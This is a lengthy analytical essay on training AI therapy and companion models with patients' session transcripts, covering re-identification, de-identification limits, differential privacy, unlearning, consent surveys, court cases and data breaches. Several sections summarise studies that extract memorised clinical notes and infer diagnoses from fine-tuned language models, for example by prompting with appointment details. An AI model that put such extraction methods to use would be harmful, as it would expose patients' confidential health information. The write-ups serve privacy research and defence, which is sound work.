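In all these experiments, the attacker already has the text. Getting it may be the hardest part, and Ford and colleagues base much of their defense of de-identified records on this point. They argue that mental health research suffers in particular when it cannot use free text, since psychiatric records contain little else. In the UK, approved researchers work on such text inside secure facilities and usually must report any identifier they find. In most projects, people need to read only a sample, and software then extracts the facts from the rest. Ford and colleagues judge the risk of re-identification under these conditions to be very low.

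They can also point out that few successful attacks are on record. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) found six attacks on health data, none of them on clinical text. One of the attacks succeeded for only 0.013% of patients, or about 1 in 7,700. The authors had a stake in the subject, since all of them consulted on de-identification. A *Correction* (2015) added that El Emam had founded the company Privacy Analytics.

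Many of the famous cases also involved weak de-identification. The Australian bills carried dates accurate to within two weeks, and Sweeney's 87% depends on full birth dates and ZIP codes. Safe Harbor would have removed all of these. This objection applies to the older attacks but not to the recent ones. Jiang and colleagues used notes from which standard software had removed the listed identifiers, and the interviews that agents traced contained few names. The 2011 review predates language models, so the lack of attacks on clinical text at that time is weak evidence about the risk now.

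The argument based on controlled access is stronger, and critics of de-identification accept much of it. Culnane and colleagues, who exposed the flaws in the Australian release, recommend giving researchers secure, controlled access to sensitive records instead of publishing them. Ford and colleagues' reassurance therefore applies only to de-identified text in a secure facility, and HIPAA places no limits on where a company sends a de-identified transcript.

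SimplePractice says that only a limited number of authorized staff see its pool, which would keep out both a stranger with a search agent and a suspicious husband. As long as that remains true, the pool is probably much safer than a published dataset. But a hacker, a buyer or a careless employee could quickly change that, leaving redaction as the patient's only protection. Access controls also don't protect a patient from an authorized employee who knows her. He could recognize her session without seeing her name, though he would come across it only by chance, since nobody can search the pool for a particular session.

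## What a trained model keeps, and whether a patient can withdraw

Restricting who can open a pool of transcripts protects patients only while the transcripts stay in the pool. If a company trains a model on them and sells access to the model, anyone with an account can try to extract the patients' words from it.

Language models retain some of their training text, which researchers call memorization. In an extraction attack, someone gets the model to write out that text, usually by typing the words that came just before it. In membership inference, someone who already has a text works out whether the developers trained the model on it. The usual test measures how well the model predicts each word, since models tend to predict their training text better than similar text they weren't trained on.

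An attacker who has the transcript of a session already knows most of what the patient would want to hide. Researchers therefore use membership inference mainly to gauge how much a model has retained. A patient could also use it to check whether a company had trained on her session, if she could get the transcript.

### Repetition and rare details

Models memorize text more readily when it recurs in their training data. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in the fine-tuning data of four small models, each appearing between one and 50 times. They gave each model the words that preceded each item and checked whether it supplied the item. Two models produced at least half of the items that had appeared ten times. A third reached half only for items that had appeared 50 times, and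 the fourth never reached half.

Patients return to the same events week after week, seldom in exactly the same words. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026) found that near-copies of a text also add to a model's memorization of it. A copy with a tenth of its tokens replaced added 60% to 65% as much as an exact copy, and one with half replaced added 13% to 19%. The effect came mostly from shared wording rather than shared meaning, so retelling a story in fresh words is safer than repeating it. Progress notes may be riskier than transcripts because clinicians often copy text from one note into the next. Appointment notes are among the data behind Talkspace's chatbot Tee.

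Small, specialized datasets increase the risk that a model will reveal its training data. *Towards Privacy-aware Mental Health AI Models* (2025) warns that mental health datasets are often small and full of unusual entries, which models reveal more readily than common ones. Engineers also tend to run a small dataset through training several times, repeating every entry.

### A test on 27,000 patients' notes

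The most detailed evidence comes from *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni et al., June 2026). The researchers further trained an open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of 192 small family practices. The model went through the notes, about a billion tokens in total, three times. The researchers chose patients whose records mentioned depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, bipolar disorder, an abortion or HIV. An ethics board had waived the requirement for patients' consent.

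The researchers then simulated attackers who knew different amounts about a patient. The least informed knew only her age, sex, marital status, occupation and number of children. Others also knew her name, or her name and some of her medications. Another had her name, date of birth, latest visit date, clinician and practice location, which an appointment reminder might show. The best informed also had the opening of her latest note. For each attacker, they had the model write a clinical note about her and looked for runs of at least 30 tokens that matched her real notes word for word.

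Copied runs of text made up 4.8% of the output when the model was given only public details, and 85.6% when it was given the opening of the latest note. The biggest increase came with the appointment details. Given only those, the model copied something in 95.9% of its attempts, drawing on nearly three notes on average. However, 36% of the copied tokens were boilerplate, such as lists of symptoms the patient did not have.

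A model can also reveal a diagnosis without copying anything. To separate leaks from guesses based on age or sex, the researchers compared patients in the training data with similar patients outside it. The scores below are AUCs, where random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attacker scores 1.

| What the attacker knew | Average score over six diagnoses | Gain from the patient's being in the training data |
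|---|---|---|
| Public details | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Public details and name | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Public details, name and medications | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| Appointment details | 0.74 | 0.22 |

With the appointment details, the score was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, but only 0.58 for depression. These scores exclude generated notes that did not mention the condition, which made up about two-thirds of the notes for abortion and HIV.

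A husband could find his wife's name, appointment date and clinician in a reminder in a shared inbox. The attack used these details to retrieve the rest of a note, but the notes in this study still contained patients' names. If a company had removed such details before training, the reminder would have had little to match. Ronaghi and colleagues accept that their results may overstate the risk for de-identified notes. They also tested a model without the further training that turns it into a chatbot, and that training could make it either less or more likely to reveal the notes. Nobody has tested what happens if the husband types the start of a story he knows his wife tells in therapy.

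### What removing names leaves behind

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned a model to make diagnoses from 10,000 inpatient records at Yale. When prompted with the beginnings of those records, the model reproduced 3,192 identifying items, mostly dates, ages and names. The records had not been de-identified, but the researchers also looked for sensitive details that de-identification would miss because they are not on the standard list of identifiers. In 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the originals, they found 98 such details, including alcohol use and a father's death.

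Stopping the training early would not have prevented this. Memorization had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while diagnostic accuracy kept improving until the seventh. In the same study, larger models memorized more than smaller ones in the same family.

The evidence is mixed for records that were de-identified before training. In *De-identification is not always enough*, Sarkar, Chuang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to assign diagnosis codes to de-identified hospital discharge summaries. Their membership test, which tries to determine whether a given summary was in the training data, scored 0.79. Removing names does little to protect against such a test, because it uses the whole text. Halving the number of summaries lowered the score to 0.75, so a smaller dataset is not always riskier.

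*Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (Nemecek, Yun and colleagues, 2025) reports an attack that scored only 0.54, barely better than guessing, on a model trained with questions and answers about de-identified records. But attacks are improving. The one in *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2025) detected between 7% and 54% of the training examples from two medical datasets while wrongly flagging 1% of examples the model had not been trained on. None of these studies used therapy sessions. Sessions are long, which makes them more like discharge summaries than short questions and answers, so the higher figures may be the better guide.

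Companies can train one model on real records, have it write synthetic ones, and then release only those or train the final model only on them. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) tested this approach on film reviews and news articles in *The Canary's Echo*. An attacker who saw only the synthetic text could still run a membership test, with scores of 0.71 and 0.66. But planted text had to appear eight times as often in the training data for this attacker to detect it as well as one with access to the model. Sarkar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write clinical notes from key phrases in real ones, and the synthetic notes that were nearly as useful as the originals carried similar privacy risks.

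Synthetic text can also repeat a rare event. *Generation and evaluation of artificial mental health records for Natural Language Processing* gives the example of a generated record stating that "the accident was widely reported in the press". That sentence contains no identifier, but a reader could look for the patient in press coverage of the accident.

### Differential privacy and what epsilon promises

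The formula for differential privacy, which limits how much a trained model can depend on any one record, appeared earlier in its simplest form. Developers of language models usually use a version with an extra term, δ:

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

As before, D and D′ are datasets that differ in one record, and epsilon (ε) caps how much more likely that record can make any result of training. The new term, δ, is a small allowance for exceptions to that cap, often 0.00001. Engineers meet this guarantee by limiting how far each example can move the model's parameters and adding random noise.

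Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that a company trained on a certain record. Leaving δ aside, the trained model can raise the attacker's confidence to at most 73% if ε is 1, or 99.3% if ε is 5. These are worst cases, and real attacks usually do much worse. At ε = 5, Noor and colleagues recovered none of their planted items from any of the four models, even items repeated 50 times. Limiting each example's influence without adding noise delayed leaks in some models but did not reliably prevent them.

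The formula protects one record, so a company's promise depends on what it counts as a record. If each session is a record with ε = 1, a patient with 20 sessions has a combined ε of 20. Her sessions could then make a given result up to e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely, so the guarantee gives her almost no protection. The allowance δ also grows. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) points out that people who contribute more records get weaker protection, which in therapy means the patients who have told the most.

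Some developers use an even smaller unit, such as a passage of 512 tokens. A 50-minute session at 150 words a minute is roughly 10,000 tokens, or about 20 passages, so a single session would have the same problem that 20 sessions had before.

A company can avoid this by counting everything from one patient as one record. But it would have to know which transcripts came from the same patient, and SimplePractice's de-coupling is designed to prevent that. Even then, the guarantee would not cover other people in the sessions. Protecting a therapist would mean treating her whole caseload as one record. A platform with 500 therapists would then have only 500 records, and the noise needed to hide one of them could obscure much of what the model was supposed to learn. Protecting a husband who also has therapy on the platform would mean grouping his sessions with his wife's, so the company would have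 to track who is related to whom.

A developer's stated ε can also mislead. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Mental Health Support with Large Language Models* (Xue, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes a counseling chatbot trained on invented dialogues held at several simulated sites, with noise added to each site's updates. At ε = 1, a membership test scored 0.72, compared with 0.74 without noise. The paper's formula sets the noise for a single update, but the standard training ran for 100 rounds, so the overall guarantee may be much weaker than ε = 1 suggests. In March 2025 NIST, the US standards agency, published guidelines to help organizations judge such claims by vendors.

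### What private training costs

Differentially private training makes models less accurate. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles and had it write articles on the same topics. In articles about recent AI products, 37.7% of the model's claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% after private fine-tuning at ε = 16 (a difference that could be chance) and 31.6% at ε = 8. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% were correct. The privately trained models made up false facts instead of just leaving out the ones they had failed to learn. They learned a fact only if it appeared several times in the training data.

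Google trained its VaultGemma model with differential privacy from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) detected no memorization in the model, but reported that it was less capable than models trained without differential privacy.

Adding noise directly to the text sacrifices even more usefulness. *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes* (Miranda, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, at strict privacy settings, the notes kept too little usable information about drug reactions to train a model to recognize them. Having a language model redact the notes first gave a better balance of privacy and usefulness.

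A companion system needs to learn how therapists talk more than it needs facts about patients, so private training might harm it less than these tests suggest. But the best argument for using real sessions is that they contain ruptures and relapses that scripts leave out. Private training limits what a model learns from anything that appears in only a few records, so a company that protected its patients well could lose some of the material it wanted from their sessions.

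### Withdrawing before and after pooling

A patient can easily withdraw a transcript before it enters the pool, because the company still knows whose it is and can delete it without affecting anything else. The signed progress note stays in the patient's record.

Once transcripts are pooled, a patient can withdraw hers only if the company kept a link between her and them. Upheal's 2023 promise of deletion requires such a link, while SimplePractice has given up the ability to delete in exchange for protection against subpoenas. A company could keep some of that ability and some of that protection by giving each patient a random code and storing it with her transcripts but not with her name. If she sent in the code, the company could delete her transcripts, though it would also have to trace any copies or datasets it had made from the pool. The code would also let the company treat her sessions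 as one record for differential privacy. But linking a year of her sessions would make her easier to recognize, and a court could order her to hand over the code.

### Withdrawing after training

Deleting a transcript does not change a model already trained on it. Training the model further on other material does not reliably remove what it memorized either. Li and colleagues compared passages memorized by a medical model before and after further fine-tuning, and found that between 50% and 87% were common to both versions. Those passages came from published medical texts rather than patients' records, but there is no obvious reason why further training would remove patients' words faster.

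The reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the patient's sessions. This is prohibitively expensive for a large model trained from scratch, but much cheaper for a fine-tuned one, because the company can go back to the original model and repeat only the last stage. The company could collect withdrawals and retrain every few months, but it would also have to retire the old version everywhere, including any copies it had licensed to others. Talkspace has said it is open to such licensing.

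Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model to avoid retraining it from scratch. A common method trains the model to get worse at predicting the withdrawn text, while continuing normal training on other text to preserve its abilities. This often hides information without removing it. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang et al., 2024) found that models treated this way kept, on average, 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, and 83% after they were compressed to lower numerical precision, a routine way to reduce the memory they need. A little further training on related text can also restore the information.

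Unlearning also requires the original text, so a company that cannot find a patient's transcript cannot make the model unlearn it. Success is hard to prove too, because a membership test that does not detect the transcript may just be weak. If a patient and her husband each described the same affair to their own therapists, removing her sessions does not remove his account.

### Orders to delete models

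The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has made several companies delete models. It accused the photo app Everalbum of keeping photos it had promised to delete when users closed their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos and the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data it had allegedly collected from children without their parents' permission. The drugstore chain Rite Aid accepted a similar requirement in 2023 over its use of face recognition.

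These settlements give an individual patient no right to withdraw. The FTC acts against companies for deception or unfair practices, and a patient who agreed to training and later changed her mind would have no such complaint. But a company that tells patients it will delete their sessions and then trains on them could be ordered to delete the whole model, as happened in the Everalbum case.

Under European law, the first question is whether the model itself contains personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models do not store any. The EDPB disagreed that December in Opinion 28/2024, which held that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, deliberately or through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Regulators must decide case by case, and may consider how well the model resists extraction and membership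 inference. The model that Ronaghi and colleagues trained would clearly fail this test. A model trained on well de-identified text with a small ε for each patient would have a much better chance of passing.

If a model is not anonymous, European patients may be entitled to have their data erased from it, and the company then faces the difficulties of retraining or unlearning. The opinion also allows regulators to order a company to erase a model it developed unlawfully. The board's July 2026 draft on anonymization still requires the risk to be insignificant, but the European Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data could put more models outside the law.

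### What a company could truthfully promise

| When the patient withdraws | What the company could promise | What it must have done |
|---|---|---|
| Before pooling | To delete her transcript and use it for nothing else | Told her the deadline, and made no other copies |
| After pooling | To remove her transcripts and leave them out of future training | Kept a link or code, and traced any copies |
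| After training | To retrain without her sessions and retire the current model by a stated date | Kept the original model, and control of every copy of the new one |

A company that de-couples transcripts can make only the first promise, and it should tell patients before they agree to pooling that they can't withdraw their transcripts afterward. A company that trains with patient-level differential privacy and a small ε can also tell each patient that its model would have been much the same without her data. No company can yet truthfully promise to remove one patient's influence from a finished model without retraining it.

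## What patients expect, and what doubt about confidentiality does to therapy

People who want companies to ask patients before training AI on their therapy sessions, or not to use the sessions at all, expect many patients to object. Others think sessions should be used to help other people, and they expect most patients to agree gladly. Surveys give some support to both expectations, and the answers depend mostly on who would receive the data.

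### Academic and commercial recipients

Jones, Nelder and colleagues (2022), in *Public opinion on sharing data from health services*, surveyed 29,275 UK residents in 2020, of whom 40% had experienced a mental health condition. Respondents rated how likely they would be to share de-identified data for research, without giving permission each time, with each of six recipients: the NHS, universities, national charities, companies researching treatments, other companies and the general public. The table shows the percentage who answered "likely" or "very likely" for two of these recipients.

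| Type of data | To the NHS | To companies not researching treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health, coded entries only | 89.2% | 20.6% |
| Mental health, coded entries only | 85.2% | 17.6% |
| Physical health, with clinicians' free text | 81.6% | 16.4% |
| Mental health, with clinicians' free text | 78.7% | 14.9% |

Support fell by 64 to 69 percentage points when an ordinary company replaced the NHS, but by at most four points when mental health data replaced physical health data, and at most eight when free text was added. Universities and charities also had strong support, while opinion was about evenly divided on companies researching treatments. Most makers of documentation tools would count as "other companies", though the maker of a companion system might say it is researching a treatment. The survey did not cover session transcripts, which contain the patient's own words and reveal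 more than a clinician's notes.

The respondents were volunteers, many of them recruited through the NHS, and included too few men, people from ethnic minorities and people with less education. Weighting the answers to match the population gave similar results, but it could not correct for a greater interest in health research among volunteers.

Kirkham, Lawrie and colleagues (2022), in *Experience of clinical services shapes attitudes to mental health data sharing*, found even more willingness among 2,187 NHS users, who were also largely self-selected. Almost 90% would share their mental health data and 93% their physical health data. But the question specified only "research purposes" and no recipient, so these figures don't show that patients would accept a company's use of their records.

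In both surveys, people who had experienced mental illness were somewhat more willing than others to share mental health data for research. Kirkham and colleagues found this after allowing for satisfaction with the NHS. Jones and colleagues also found that this group was less willing than others to let health services pass on identifiable mental health data for their own care. Perhaps they worry more about a clinician or receptionist seeing their data under their name than about a researcher seeing it anonymously.

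The difference between recipients was smaller in a 2015 survey of 2,601 Americans, summarized in the review *Health data sharing attitudes towards primary and secondary use of data*. The survey asked about a planned national study that would collect health data and biological samples. About 71% of respondents would share with American academic researchers and 52% with drug company researchers. Drug companies are closer to Jones and colleagues' "companies researching treatments" than to a software firm, so the two surveys agree more than their figures suggest.

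### How wording changes the answers

Jones and colleagues tested the effect of framing by showing each person one of three statements before the questions. One was neutral, one stressed the sensitivity of mental health data, and one stressed the value of treating physical and mental health together. The sensitivity statement slightly lowered people's willingness to share identifiable mental health data for care. For research, none of the statements significantly affected willingness to share either kind of data considered separately. They avoided alarming language, though, and note that other researchers have found larger effects by stressing what could go wrong if people did not consent.

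The form of consent mattered more in the American survey, which randomly assigned people to different consent arrangements. Of those offered one-time broad consent, 64% were willing to take part, compared with 72% to 75% of those who could decide study by study, choose from a menu or change their choices over time. Asking patients more often might therefore lead more of them to take part, at least among those who answer the requests.

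Some of the opposition to companies could come from ignorance of how they use data. *Commercial or industrial use of mental health data for research* (Jones, Barber and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test. It describes a British advisory group of 12 people with personal or family experience of mental illness, who took an induction course on health data research and heard from industry representatives before writing guidelines. They still concluded that companies should not get free-text mental health records without consent. The members had applied for the role and are too few to represent patients generally, but they show that people can still object after a good deal of explanation.

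More explanation can also make people more reluctant to consent. Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, surveyed 103 patients of a New York hospital system who said a doctor had used an AI scribe during their visits. After reading basic information about the tool, 82% agreed to its use. When the researchers added details about its AI features, data storage and the companies involved, 55% agreed. The longer text added several facts at once, so it is unclear which of them changed patients' minds, and being asked twice may itself have made them suspicious. Most of the patients were college graduates, and the study covered outpatient care in general. Even so, a patient who agrees to a tool after a therapist's brief explanation might not agree to what happens to the transcript afterward.

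Doctors in the study had doubts too. One learned that the product team would store transcripts for up to a year and study them to improve the technology, and told the researchers, "that didn't make me comfortable."

### Why chatbot users answered differently

The results in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) seem to contradict the British survey. The researchers gave 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each, in which someone shared the user's conversations. The scenarios varied at random in seven respects, including recipient, purpose, consent and the removal of personal details. Participants rated how appropriate each scenario was from 0 to 100, and the average was 37.6.

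Collecting data without telling users lowered the rating by about four points compared with asking for consent. Leaving in personally identifying information lowered it by two points, and not anonymizing the conversations lowered it by a little over one. The recipient made no detectable difference. Scenarios where the data went to a big technology company were rated 1.3 points higher than those where it went to a hospital, but that could easily be chance. Using the data to train future AI models was rated about the same as using it to improve users' experience. Asking for consent was rated no better than only informing people, perhaps because the scenarios didn't say whether the user had agreed.

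The study was large enough to detect a big difference between recipients. Its design may explain part of the contrast with the British survey. Tran and colleagues' participants had to take in seven changing details at a time, while the British respondents rated each recipient directly and so had reason to compare them. The origin of the data probably matters too. ChatGPT users had already given their conversations to a technology company, whereas NHS patients had given theirs to a health service. The patients therefore had much less reason to expect a company to receive their information, as the theory of contextual integrity would suggest. Most therapy patients are in the same position as the NHS patients, so the British results are the better guide to their views.

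### What patients hold back

Patients may dislike how their data is used and still speak just as freely in therapy. So views that rest on the confidentiality of therapy need evidence that doubt about it changes what patients say.

In a survey by Lawrence and colleagues, 35% of patients expected to censor themselves about mental health if an AI scribe was on, 41% about sexual health and 51% about illegal activity. For a routine physical exam, 63% said the scribe would not change their behaviour. In *Exploring the Views of Young People*, a UK survey, 11% strongly agreed that they would be less likely to use NHS mental health services if they knew that researchers would receive their data. That is a small minority, but the question was about researchers, the recipients people trust most, and these respondents might avoid treatment altogether rather than only censor themselves during it.

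Both results are people's predictions about themselves, and predictions about privacy are often unreliable. Tran and colleagues' participants mostly doubted that their chats would stay private, and 82% rated such conversations as sensitive. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, and 27% had used it for mental health support. Doubt had not stopped these users from raising the subjects, though they might have said more if they had trusted the company.

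Patients already keep a lot from clinicians for reasons other than doubts about confidentiality. *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* reports on two online samples of American adults (2,011 and 2,499 people). Among those who had experienced depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse or sexual assault, 48% in one sample and 40% in the other had hidden at least one of these from a clinician. More than 70% of those who withheld something cited embarrassment, and more than half did not want the clinician to judge or lecture them. In *Why People Conceal Mental Health Problems*, an analysis of about 90 TikTok videos, 17 videos mentioned a wish to avoid hospitalization and only three mentioned doubts about a therapist's confidentiality.

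These results could mean that confidentiality matters less to patients than therapists think. They could equally mean that patients seldom mention it because they take it for granted, and that it would matter more if they had reason to doubt it. Embarrassment also depends on the audience. A patient who can barely tell her therapist about an affair may find it even harder if she thinks a company's staff will read the transcript.

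Therapists have observed that recording affects patients. Marisa Cohen, a couples and sex therapist, told NPR that clients sense something else listening, which can subtly change what they disclose. Marcucci-Morris, the Kaiser social worker, said in the American Community Media article that The Markup published that recording "changes the patient's demeanor." Neither had measured the effect. In primary care, according to *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, patients may ask the doctor to turn the tool off partway through a visit, or hesitate when the conversation turns to mental or sexual health.

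By contrast, most of the clinicians Lawrence and colleagues studied felt their rapport with patients was unchanged, and some patients liked getting more of the doctor's attention. But doctors in both studies sometimes chose not to use the tool with certain patients, so the studies may have left out some of the people whom recording would affect most.

None of these studies measured what patients disclose when they know that a company may train AI on their sessions. Researchers could measure this by randomly assigning volunteers to have their session transcripts either deleted or used for training, and telling each patient which. After each session, the patients would report privately on anything they had held back, because transcripts cannot show what a patient decided not to say.

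### The reasoning in *Jaffee v. Redmond*

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996) is an influential legal statement that therapy needs confidentiality. In 1991, Mary Lu Redmond, an Illinois police officer, shot and killed Ricky Allen while she was on duty. She then had about 50 counseling sessions with Karen Beyer, a clinical social worker. Allen's family sued and asked for Beyer's notes, but Redmond and Beyer refused to hand them over, even after the judge ordered it. The judge told the jurors they could presume the notes were unfavorable to Redmond, and they awarded $545,000. An appeals court overturned the verdict, and the Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two, holding that federal courts cannot compel disclosure of what patients tell licensed therapists during treatment.

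Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that a physician can often treat an illness using examinations and tests, but a therapist depends on what the patient is willing to say. Much of what patients say could embarrass or disgrace them, so the "mere possibility of disclosure" may prevent the trust that treatment requires. The public also benefits from treatment, for instance when police officers get help after a shooting. Stevens argued that courts would lose little evidence by protecting these conversations, because patients who feared disclosure would not make damaging statements.

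The appeals court wanted judges to weigh the patient's privacy against the need for evidence in each case. The Supreme Court rejected this because patients must be able to predict whether their words will be protected, and an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all." That reasoning also applies to a company that reserves the right to use transcripts in new ways, since the patient has to decide what to say before she knows what the company will do with her words.

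In dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia asked how many people avoid therapy, or lie in it, for fear of a lawsuit. He pointed out that therapy had thrived before the privilege existed: "Were the patients paying money to lie to their analysts all those years?" The majority cited studies only through briefs from the American Psychiatric Association and the American Psychological Association, whose members had an interest in the outcome. Scalia's question is still a good one, because the surveys described above mostly show what people expect to do.

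The privilege recognized in *Jaffee* restricts courts rather than companies, and a patient can waive it. The Court also expected that it would not apply if a therapist could prevent serious harm only by disclosing what a patient said. In a lawsuit, everyone knows whose words they are hearing, whereas training on well de-identified transcripts does not expose the patient in that way. *Jaffee* is therefore good authority that confidentiality matters in treatment, but it does not establish that training on de-identified sessions would make patients less open.

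### Molly Quinn

Molly Quinn, a 31-year-old librarian in Fayetteville, Arkansas, had been seeing her therapist for two years when the therapist mentioned trying an AI tool for notes. Quinn wanted to know where her words would go and asked for time to research it. Halfway through that session, she noticed that the therapist had propped up an iPad instead of writing as usual. She realized it was recording, froze briefly, then went on talking.

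Quinn began to feel sick about it only after she left. She told NPR that she "felt completely violated", and she canceled her next appointment. The therapist offered to stop using the tool, but Quinn no longer trusted her. By January Quinn had found another therapist and had said from the start that she did not want AI in her sessions.

Quinn's case shows that recording without consent can end a good therapeutic relationship, although a hidden tape recorder might have done the same. She does not name the tool or suggest that a company trained anything on her words. She kept talking during the session and lost her trust afterward, so a study of that session alone might have missed the harm.

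### Jennifer Kamrass

The other two cases involve stored records rather than AI training. They are relevant because a company has to store text to train on it, and as long as the text can be traced to a patient, a court can order the company to produce it and a thief can use it against her.

In 2021, the hospital company AdventHealth dismissed Jennifer Kamrass, a nurse practitioner who was nearly nine months pregnant. She began writing to a therapist on Talkspace, a benefit AdventHealth provided, about her marriage, finances and self-esteem. Over the following months she filed a pregnancy discrimination claim, and her therapist agreed to testify for her. AdventHealth's lawyers then obtained a court order for her Talkspace records and, two years after she had written to the therapist, produced a transcript of every word she had typed, Proof News reported. The therapist was shocked at how much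 they had. Kamrass lost the case because the judge found too little support for her claim. AdventHealth maintained that it had dismissed her because it was closing a facility.

*Jaffee* did not keep her messages out of the case. Proof News does not give the court's reasons, but a patient who sues can lose the privilege. In another case, a federal judge in the Southern District of Florida explained that a plaintiff waives it by putting her mental condition in controversy, though the judge was not convinced that this plaintiff had done so.

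Kamrass's experience shows that a transcript gives an opponent much more than a few lines in a progress note would. Proof News does not report that her messages decided the case or that Talkspace did anything wrong by obeying the order. AI training did not cause the exposure, since her messages were the therapy itself and Talkspace would have had some record of them anyway. But its plans for AI give it another reason to keep old messages, and a patient who hears about her case might reasonably write less.

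A spoken session is different because no one needs to keep a transcript once the therapist has signed the note. If a documentation company deletes the transcript at that point, it has nothing to give an employer's lawyers two years later. The risk is greatest if a company or therapist keeps transcripts under patients' names, and much smaller once the transcripts are de-coupled from those names.

### The Vastaamo breach

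A hacker stole patients' records from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, and used them to blackmail the company and then the patients themselves. The breach affected 33,000 people, according to ponder's *He called himself an ‘untouchable hacker god’*, an entry on an article recommendation site. In July 2026 Finland's Supreme Court refused Aleksanteri Kivimäki permission to appeal, so his prison sentence for the breach stands. The authorities were looking for him at the time, the newspaper Kaleva reported in *Aleksanteri Kivimäki on etsintäkuulutettu* (2026).

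Victims of the Vastaamo data breach can receive €1,000 to €2,000 for their suffering, depending on how sensitive the exposed therapy details were (Piiroinen, 2026, *Vastaamo-uhrien korvausten maksimi 2 000 euroon*). Finland's Insurance Court set these amounts and in June raised the awards of 11 victims (Kaleva, 2026, *Vakuutusoikeus korotti yli kymmenen Vastaamo-uhrin kärsimyskorvauksia*). Finnish law therefore treats the exposure of what someone said in therapy as an injury in itself, and as a worse one if the details were more intimate.

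The case is a strong argument against storing identifiable sessions for longer than care requires. It is a weaker argument against pooling de-identified sessions, because a blackmailer would first have to re-identify the patients, though AI agents are making that easier. The compensation rulings don't show whether other Finns became more guarded with their therapists after the breach.

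## What this means for companion systems people can trust

A companion system is aligned if it acts in its users' interests and as its maker says it does. The source of its training data could matter here by affecting how the model behaves, or by giving users evidence about the company that runs it.

### The objection that origin makes no difference

If two companies train the same model on identical transcripts, one with the patients' consent and the other without, the two models will treat a lonely user equally well, because consent doesn't change the text of a transcript. The patients may have a complaint against the second company, but its users don't seem to have one.

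Ash lends some support to this objection. Nobody outside Slingshot AI knows what the patients behind Ash's training data agreed to. Yet *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) found that Ash gave potentially harmful answers to 6.2% of prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drug use, compared with 18% to 52% for six general-purpose models. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot, and the study tested the models without the instructions and safeguards that finished products add. Still, nothing in the results suggests that uncertain permissions made Ash less safe for its users.

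The objection is right about the model but less convincing about the service, because a user also depends on a company that stores what she types, decides who reads it and can replace the model at any time.

### What users can infer from the maker's conduct

Users cannot see what a company does with their conversations, so they have to judge it partly by its record. A company that used therapy sessions in ways the patients would not have expected may well do the same with users' chats, which are similar material and just as useful to it.

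This inference has limits, because companies change hands, as Talkspace did in August 2026, and some allegations are disputed. Becker's Hospital Review's *Former Talkspace employees claim mobile therapy company mines transcripts for marketing purposes* summarizes a 2020 New York Times report. Two former employees said that Talkspace's data scientists had searched clients' transcripts for common phrases and passed those phrases to the marketing team, but Talkspace denied this. A user should not give much weight to a disputed account of what earlier managers did.

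She has a better reason for concern if the company is still doing the same thing. Each conversation with a companion system can be used to train the next version. King, Klyman and colleagues examined the privacy policies of six leading US developers and concluded that all six appear to train on their users' chats. Tech Brew reported that Slingshot also trains on users' chats with Ash. Talkspace's *What Is Informed Consent?*, a help page for Tee, says that users' conversations "may be recorded and analyzed to improve the service".

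Reusing conversations can also protect users. Stamatis and colleagues checked 20,000 of Ash's conversations for signs of suicide risk or self-harm, and clinicians read more than 900 of them. They found three conversations about self-harm in which Ash offered no crisis resources. One user had invented a code of shapes and colors for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. The separate safety software missed the later coded messages, but Ash interpreted them correctly and offered help. Someone writing test dialogues would probably not have thought of such a code.

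The users in that study had opted in to sharing data for research. Their consent was especially important because the published paper describes the code in enough detail that a friend who knew it might recognize the user. Slingshot's study shows that a company can properly ask its users for consent even if the permissions behind its original training data are unclear. Past use of patients' sessions is therefore a reason to check how a company treats users' chats, but it doesn't prove that the company mishandles them.

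Users can only check what companies tell them. Several participants in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) chose Anthropic's Claude over ChatGPT because of the data protections Anthropic stated at the time. One used Claude almost exclusively for mental health and wellness. Some users act on such information, so a company that omits it keeps them from making an informed choice.

Talkspace's main page for Tee mentions only therapy skills. Another help page, *What Is Tee?*, says the model was trained on "real clinical data" but does not say that the data came from Talkspace's own patients. A former patient who would refuse to use a product built from sessions like hers would have to find that page and guess where the data came from.

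### Three separate questions

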